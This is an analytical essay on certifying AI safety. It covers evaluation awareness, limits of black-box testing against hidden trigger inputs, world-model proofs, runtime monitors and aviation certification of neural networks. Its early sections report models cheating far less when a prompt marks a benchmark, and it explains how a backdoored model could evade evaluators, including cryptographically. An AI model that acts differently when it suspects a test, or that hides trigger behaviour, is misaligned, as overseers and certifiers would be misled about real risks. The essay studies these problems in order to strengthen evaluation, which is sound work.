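Several studies have found that recognising a test has little effect on how a model acts. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a 2025 study of 25 models found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent between test and other contexts in only five. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models in which adding statements such as "this is a test" to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers.

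*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a less reassuring result from the system card. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic noted that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious in real use.

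The study reporting the largest change also provides the weakest evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the top of the prompt announced a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a developer whose tests are all recognisable could certify a cheating rate near 7 per cent for a system that cheats about five times as often when nothing marks the task as a test.

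Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite error. All six of their models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because the models guessed at what the test was measuring. When they guessed correctly, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and so ignored the warning, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. A certificate from that test would have been too pessimistic. So a developer can't correct for models recognising a test by adding a fixed safety margin, because she doesn't know the direction of the error until she has data from real use.

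*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment from such tests, because the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### A limit on what tests can reveal

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates how badly tests can mislead when their inputs differ from those in deployment. An evaluator has one of two models but doesn't know which. The safe model has an expected loss of ℓ₀ everywhere. The unsafe one behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, where its expected loss is ℓ₁. Four quantities matter:

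- ε, the probability that a test input is a trigger,
- δ, the probability that a deployment input is a trigger,
- L, the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, and
- m, the number of tests, which the evaluator draws at random from the test distribution.

Whatever formula she uses to estimate the risk in deployment, her expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

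The probability that none of the m tests contains a trigger is (1 − ε)^m. In that case both models give the same answers, so the evaluator must report the same number for both. But their true risks differ by δL, so her two errors add up to at least δL, and the larger is at least δL/2. Multiplying by the probability of a run without triggers gives a lower bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. This is twice the published bound, because Srivastava's proof uses a general lemma on distinguishing two hypotheses that loses a factor of two.

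Suppose a trigger occurs once in a million test inputs but in 10 per cent of deployment inputs, and always causes a failure in the unsafe model but never in the safe one. The chance of meeting no trigger in 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m, is about 0.905, and the published formula gives an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points. The direct argument raises this lower bound to 4.5 points, because an evaluator who has seen no failures can do no better than guess a risk of 5 per cent when the true risk is either 0 or 10 per cent. By the rule of three, she would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one trigger.

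Hoeffding's bound is still correct here because it covers only the test distribution. If only one in a million deployment inputs contained a trigger, as in the test distribution, the published limit would fall to about one in 4.4 million, which is too low to cause concern.

The unsafe model need not have any hidden intention. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with almost no snow and sold to someone who drives only in snow. But the theorem covers the worse of two models that somebody has constructed to be hard to tell apart, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

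The result for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier answers is also much weaker than readers may expect from the abstract. The limit becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε in place of δ, which in the example is again about one in 4.4 million. The proof hides the triggers at random, so they are as rare in deployment as in testing. To get a large gap against such evaluators, Srivastava relies on cryptography and argues, under standard but unproven assumptions, that a model could fail throughout deployment while no efficient evaluator limited to its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from a safe one.

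### Replies to the limit

The theorem does not apply to random checks of real traffic, because the evaluator then samples triggers at the rate δ. If δ is 10 per cent, 29 checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger, whereas 100,000 tests before release had less than a 10 per cent chance. If the evaluator selects the cases after the system has answered, the system also has no sign of a test to detect.

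The checks have to use what the system really did. OpenAI warns that a new model tested on replays of old conversations before release may detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies from its tools. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with ones written by the model under study, but traces of the original author's style remained.

Access to a model's internals might reveal a trigger state that no answer has shown. Srivastava considers a probe, a small program that reads the internal state and reports whether the model is in its trigger mode. Its quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. The paper claims that estimating the deployment risk to within a margin r, with a probability of failure of at most η, takes

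m ≥ ( 18 / (γ² r²) ) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8, and a margin of 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.5 million of each.

This formula is not safe to use because its proof contains a mistake. The step that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors leaves out how common triggers are. If triggers make up 10 per cent of deployment inputs and the model fails on exactly those inputs, the paper's estimate with that probe converges to a risk of 1.2 per cent, when the true risk is 10 per cent. A corrected version should be possible, but it would still require inputs from deployment. A developer who can have those inputs labelled doesn't need the probe, because averaging the loss over about 18,000 of them gives the same margin by Hoeffding's inequality.

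A probe is more useful where labels are expensive, because it can check every input with little compute and flag suspicious ones for people to examine. But someone must first measure how many triggers it catches, and that number is unknown for triggers nobody has found.

The remaining reply is to control the inputs. Engineers call the written list of conditions under which a system may operate its *operational design domain*, and a simple program can enforce parts of it, for instance by rejecting pictures that are too dark. This can remove triggers that fall outside the permitted conditions. It doesn't control how often each permitted condition occurs, so the failure rate can still change inside the domain.

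### Deployments that come close to a fixed distribution

The distribution most clearly stays fixed when the data is a closed archive. Suppose a hospital wants a model to assign diagnosis codes to a million old records. It draws 10,000 at random, has experts check the model's codes, and uses the model for the rest if the error rate is low enough. The records already exist, so the model can't influence them and nobody can add hostile ones. Because the hospital chose the sample at random, nothing in a record indicates whether the experts will check it. A fixed-distribution certificate is justified here, at least for the average number of wrong codes.

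New records at the same hospital may not follow the same distribution, because doctors who know that a model reads their notes may start to write for it. If payment depends on the codes, some may learn which phrases bring in more money.

A camera that inspects metal parts under constant lighting also comes fairly close to having a fixed distribution, because its surroundings vary little and few people want it to fail. But its output still affects which parts it sees later. Engineers who see many rejected parts will repair the machine that makes them, and the defects that remain may be ones the camera handles badly. A supplier paid for each accepted part also has a reason to find out which flaws get through. These changes are usually slow enough for regular checks to catch.

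A public chatbot is much further from having a fixed distribution, because users adapt to it and attackers share what works. An agent that can browse, write files and send messages is probably the worst case, since its own actions determine much of what it reads next.

A developer who believes her deployment distribution is close to fixed can test this. She can check whether a classifier trained to distinguish the certification inputs from recent ones, as in the estimate of domain distance, does better than chance. She can also check whether the system voices or internally represents a suspicion of being tested equally often in both sets, as it should if the distribution is fixed. To detect attackers, she can check whether the kinds of input the system failed on last month are growing faster than the rest.

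An operator can test whether the system is causing a shift by keeping it out of a randomly chosen tenth of sites and comparing their inputs with those of the other sites. Seasons and news affect both groups, so a lasting difference points to the system. If she can't hold sites back, she has to infer the cause from the data stream alone, a problem that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses.

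None of these comparisons can show that a very low limit on failures still holds. With 10,000 inputs in each set, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 1.4 percentage points in how often the classifier answers "recent". A real shift of that size could go unnoticed, and if the new inputs all caused failures, the failure rate would rise by nearly five times the 0.29 per cent that the chatbot's certificate allowed. Labelled random checks cost more, but they measure failures directly.

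## Which assumptions can be checked

A developer who relies on a generalisation bound can check its assumption by testing whether recent inputs still resemble the certification sample. An engineer who relies on a proof has to check whether the world behaves as the world model describes. Either assumption can be slightly wrong for a long time before anyone notices, so it matters how someone would find out and how much of the guarantee still holds in the meantime.

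### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a proof. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps within the world model, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

They give no figures for it, but small errors add up quickly. If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proved property has a 99 per cent chance of holding over 10 steps. This falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, over 1,000 steps and to below 1 per cent over 5,000. These are lower limits, because some of the model's errors may not matter, such as getting the colour of a passing van wrong.

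A small shift seems to do much less damage to a generalisation bound because the bound limits the risk of a single answer, while the 37 per cent is the chance of getting through a whole run without a violation. By the total variation inequality, a shift of 0.1 per cent raises a certified limit of 0.29 per cent to 0.39 per cent, and the limit stays there for the millionth answer as long as the distribution moves no further. At a failure rate of 0.39 per cent, 1,000 independent answers have a 2 per cent chance of containing no failures.

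For a fair comparison, suppose the certified risk was zero before the shift, as it would be with a proof. The shift could then cause failures at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and the chance of 1,000 answers without a failure would again be 37 per cent. Errors in the two assumptions can therefore build up over time in the same way, and the bound seems more robust only because its guarantee is weaker.

Both calculations also need a value for ε, which the engineer can estimate by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If he checks 3,000 steps and finds no wrong predictions, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 0.1 per cent. To be 99 per cent assured over a run of 1,000 steps, he needs an ε of about 0.001 per cent, and showing that takes 300,000 steps without an error. The inference works only if future steps come from the same distribution as those he checked,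 which is the assumption the world model was supposed to replace.

The engineer has one advantage, which is that a world model's faults may show up long before anyone gets hurt, because the model yields many predictions at every step, about speeds, distances and temperatures. Hoeffding's bound yields only one prediction, about the average loss, and the developer can test it only by labelling cases or waiting for failures.

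Many errors in a model are also matters of degree. Suppose a car's world model assumes that pedestrians never move faster than 3 metres per second, and the car needs two seconds to stop. The proof requires a gap of 6 metres, and the engineer adds 1 metre as a margin. Somebody running at 3.5 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time, so the margin absorbs any error up to half a metre per second. The proof guarantees nothing for a runner at 4 metres per second.

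A generalisation bound depends on how many such runners there are, whatever their speed. If one encounter in a thousand now involves somebody faster than anyone in the sampled conditions, the certified limit rises by 0.1 percentage points, whether they run at 4 metres per second or at 8. Other guarantees have other weak points:

| What the guarantee assumes | How someone can check it | Effect of a small error |
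|---|---|---|
| New cases follow the sampled distribution | Compare the inputs and label some new cases | The limit on the failure rate rises by at most the total variation distance |
| The world model includes everything relevant that can happen | Compare its predictions with events | None within the safety margin, but no limit at all beyond it |
| The true theory is on a guardrail's list | No known way for an open-ended setting | The guardrail may permit a harm that no listed theory predicts |
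| Every deployment case can come up in a random check | Audit the rule that draws the cases | If 1 per cent of cases can never come up, the limit rises by at most 1 percentage point |
| No single decision can cost more than a fixed amount | Test the system's permissions and security | The permitted total loss rises in proportion to that amount |

Random checks stand out here because the developer can make their assumption true herself, by drawing the cases by lot.

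### A restricted domain and a fixed distribution

People sometimes object that proofs cover only conditions listed in advance. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) replies that statistical guarantees have a parallel limit. The paper considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate can be a classifier trained to tell safe changes from unsafe ones, or a verifier that accepts a change only if it can prove the result safe.

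The verifier starts from a controller that engineers have already checked on a list of scenarios, in each of which it keeps a distance of at least m from every obstacle. L is the furthest that its path can move for each unit of change in its parameters. The verifier accepts any change smaller than

r = m / L

For example, if the controller always stays 2 metres clear and its path moves by at most 4 metres per unit of change, any change smaller than 0.5 units moves the path by less than 2 metres and can't cause a collision. The proof covers only the listed scenarios, and the classifier's guarantee covers only the distribution it learned from. Scrivens points out that both gates need fresh validation when conditions change.

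Within the permitted conditions, however, every change the verifier accepts is safe in every listed scenario, while the classifier is right only most of the time. This difference matters when changes keep coming. In one calculation, Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves, one standard deviation apart. A classifier strict enough to accept only one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that accepts half of the safe changes.

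The difference is smaller than these numbers suggest. All the changes that the verifier accepts lie within a distance r of one starting point, so however many a system accepts, it stays within r of that point until somebody verifies a new one. The limit on classifiers also assumes that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do, but the proof shows that there are no unsafe changes within r. A classifier that used the distance from the starting point could accept the same changes as the verifier. The verifier does better because engineers know more about the region around that point.

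The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. If engineers fix the margin m in advance, draw 3,000 scenarios at random from deployment, and find that the controller keeps that margin in all of them, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it will do so in at least 99.9 per cent of new scenarios. If L also holds in those scenarios, the same bound applies to every change the verifier accepts. The guarantee is then exact for the listed scenarios and statistical for the rest.

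For language models, the difficulty is finding L. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an adaptor of 147,456 numbers. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L by nudging the adaptor in 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin. All 50 changes then tried within the permitted distance were safe. The preprint describes this success as conditional on the estimate, and derives L by mathematics alone only for adaptors with up to 17,408 numbers. Scrivens regards the estimate as an engineering claim that others can refute, which makes it better to depend on than an error rate that no classifier can bring to zero.

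Random nudges are a poor way to find the worst direction, though. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 1/384. If perplexity rose steeply in only one direction, the steepest of 100 random nudges would usually show less than 1 per cent of the true slope. Even multiplied by five, the estimate of L would be more than 20 times too low.

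The 50 safe changes don't settle the matter either. The margin was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, which gives a permitted distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53. No change that small could have been unsafe unless L was at least 38 times the estimate. Treated as a random sample, the 50 successes give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 6 per cent of such changes are unsafe. So at this scale the proof depends on an estimate of L from a sample, and the usual questions about samples apply again.

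### Doubts about building the model

L is a single number in one small model of the world. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can get a whole world model right for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson made this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Ammann quotes and answers his main points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that proofs will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified that a program on board had no design faults, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail.

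Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions such a model needs, like the state of a patient's cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists don't even know what all human DNA does.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but she distinguishes an exact model from a sound one, meaning one whose implications are all true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model needs much less information about the starting conditions than one that predicts the exact temperature. Engineers can also leave out detail that doesn't affect whether the specification is met. Google DeepMind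 trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players.

This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions fairly well where a safe range is easy to state, but it helps less with biology. Somebody who doesn't know what a DNA sequence does can build a sound model by treating every unfamiliar sequence as possibly lethal, but the model wouldn't be useful because a verifier using it would reject nearly all new research. The table-tennis robot has the opposite problem. Its model is useful, but as Ammann says, nobody has certified how far the model's three springs may depart from real rubber.

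Her second line of defence is a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they diverge, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can check whether it is.

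A monitor can also help a great deal. Suppose the model is wrong with probability 0.1 per cent per step, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of its errors early enough for the cautious controller to prevent harm. Only one step in 100,000 then has an uncaught error, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises from 37 to 99 per cent. But somebody has to justify the 99 per cent catch rate for errors not yet seen, and show that the cautious controller is safe in conditions that the model got wrong.

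Engineers have a design, called a black-box simplex architecture, for making sure that there is enough time to recover. It lets a capable but untrusted controller operate as long as a simple trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead. This works for a drone that can always climb away from an obstacle, but not for a chatbot that has just explained how to make a toxin, because no later action can withdraw the explanation.

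Dickson expects guarantees to hold only for short periods, if at all. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful, and that operators could deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. By the formula above, however, shorter runs alone do not raise the overall assurance. Ten runs of 100 steps, each 90 per cent assured, are together 37 per cent assured, the same as one run of 1,000 steps. The gain has to come from what people do between runs, such as correcting the model after comparing it with the latest events.

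The earlier defence was that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Ammann adds that these assumptions aren't obviously more contentious than those of other approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a system powerful enough to take control from people would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for an accurate model of it to exist.

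That argument is weaker than it seems. An attacker has to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier's model must cover all of them. The attacker's knowledge could also be stored in network weights that nobody can interpret, whereas people should be able to audit the verifier's model. Some disasters, such as the release of a virus, can be caused without predicting their course.

Explicit assumptions let engineers write a model's limits into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for physics. A proof could rest on the best current theories and also require that the system never enters conditions in which those theories might fail. Instruments can often measure whether the system stays within such limits, but not the accuracy of the model as a whole.

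### Aviation's attempt to join the two

Aviation is a good source of evidence because its regulators work with numerical targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and its engineers already write world models for flight controllers. From July 2019 to March 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autopilots, studied how to certify neural networks for aircraft. Their example was a system that guides landings by finding the runway in camera images. EASA called their joint report a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", and noted that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case.

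A second project ran until May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft as its example. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), now available in an extended version, describes what the two organisations call the W-shaped process. This adapts the V-shaped cycle engineers usually follow to specify, build and verify a system.

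The process starts with written requirements. Developers collect data to match them, choose a training method, train a model, and evaluate it on separate test data. Learning theory is used in this evaluation, which should yield a performance guarantee for new data and an account of how the model fails. Both go into the aircraft's safety assessment. The developers then convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. Finally, an independent check establishes whether the data represented the requirements.

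Suppose the safety assessment allows a landing system to misplace the runway without warning the crew on at most one approach in 100,000. If an independent instrument catches 99 per cent of the network's errors, the network itself may err on one approach in 1,000, and 3,000 test approaches without an error would certify that. A generalisation bound can provide an error limit of this size. At one landing per flight hour, the rate of undetected errors is still ten thousand times the one-in-a-billion target, so other parts of the aircraft have to provide the remaining reduction in risk. The 3,000 test approaches have to be separate descents, because thousands of pictures from one descent show the same runway in the same light.

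### Keeping the model and the data within the guarantee

Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after a network is moved from the development computer to the aircraft. Converting a network often means storing its numbers less precisely, which creates a slightly different model that nobody has tested. Similarly, some critics of guaranteed safe AI ask how an outsider could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of her.

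For the network, a developer can check this easily by running the original and the converted model on the same pictures and counting how often their answers differ. If they disagree on 0.1 per cent of pictures, the converted model's error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher, because it can only make a new error where its answer has changed. The pictures need no labels, so she can use millions of them. If the models agree on all of 300,000 pictures, she can be 95 per cent confident that the increase is at most 0.001 percentage points.

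The data are harder to check. The developer compares them with the operational design domain, which is the list of conditions in which the system may operate. For a landing system, the list might include daylight, a minimum visibility, paved runways and a maximum angle of approach. Under EASA's framework, the developer should define such a domain for the learned component as well as for the whole aircraft function. An inspector can use the list to look for gaps in the data, such as having no examples of a wet runway facing a low sun.

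Even a complete list of conditions doesn't show how often each will occur. The developer can avoid relying on those frequencies by certifying each combination of conditions separately. Suppose she divides the domain into 200 combinations and wants 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most one in 1,000 in every one of them. She has to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure between them, so each combination needs about 8,300 tests without an error, or nearly 1.7 million in total. The guarantee then holds even if every flight takes place in the hardest combination.

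This makes the certificate much less dependent on the distribution. The developer no longer assumes anything about how common wet runways are, but she still assumes that the wet runways in her tests are like those pilots will encounter. That assumption may fail if an airport installs a new kind of lighting. Dividing the domain more finely weakens the assumption but requires more tests.

The aviation reports add in-flight monitoring for conditions that no list anticipated. According to Cima and colleagues, an "essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee is that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. The safety assessment therefore pairs the bound with a monitor that looks for violations of the bound's main assumption, much as Ammann wants a monitor beside a world model. Such a monitor has the same weaknesses as the input-based alarms described earlier.

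Other components smooth out isolated errors. A tracker combines detections over time, so a network that misses an aircraft in one frame may find it in the next. If the network missed 1 per cent of frames independently, it would miss five in a row once in ten billion attempts. But if one aircraft in 10,000 is white against white cloud and the network never detects it, the chance of five misses in a row is at least one in 10,000. Both cases can satisfy the same bound on the error rate per frame.

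Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), a report for the American aviation regulator, divides the work in the same way. It treats the coverage of the data, the network's performance and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately. It also covers the later steps that convert the network's output to a position, filter it and track the runway, as well as results from flight tests. A generalisation bound applies directly only to the network's performance.

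### What the aviation work establishes

The projects show that a regulator was willing to take learning theory seriously as part of a larger argument, but not that it has accepted a bound as proof of safety. Cima and colleagues include staff of both EASA and Daedalean, a company with a commercial interest in certification, and the report states that it creates no expectation of future approval.

In April 2021, EASA opened a consultation on its first usable guidance for machine learning, which drew on both projects. The guidance was also cautious, covering only what EASA calls Level 1, systems that assist a human. EASA planned to develop formal rules in a later phase and to deal with fully autonomous flight after that. A later EASA document presents the landing system alongside other use cases, including a tool that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, automatic taxiing, and the prediction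 of climb and descent rates for air traffic control. All are narrow functions with physical or procedural limits that someone can write down.

The fixed-distribution assumption is also unusually easy to defend for runways, because they change slowly, pilots have charts of them, and people rarely alter them to fool a camera. If the assumption still needs a written domain, separate data checks, an independent instrument and a monitor there, it can't by itself justify much confidence in the safety of a public chatbot.

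### What developers of frontier AI offer instead

Developers of the most capable models have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument for a system's safety, from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as being at an early stage. A generalisation bound or a proof about a world model could be one piece of evidence in a safety case.

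*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' plans from 2025, quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The quoted commitment specifies no failure rate, confidence level or distribution of inputs. According to the comparison, Google DeepMind's internal safety councils consider the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

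OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. An explanation like the one in the Governance Framework can satisfy a reviewer without including a number that anyone could recompute.

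The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues does include a regret bound, though only as a research proposal. Companies have understandably not gone further, because a general chatbot accepts any text that a person or program can write, whereas a landing system's domain can be described in a few pages.

A developer could still use a bound in a safety case if she also put numbers on her other doubts. Suppose she certifies, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.29 per cent of a chatbot's answers are harmful. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that graders overlook enough harm to put the true rate above that limit, and a 10 per cent chance that the traffic has changed too much since the sample for the limit to hold. The chance that something is wrong is then at most 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 per cent, so she can claim the limit with only 75 per cent assurance. Testing ten times as many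 answers at the same limit could remove at most the first 5 points, so better graders and a fresh random sample from live traffic would help more.
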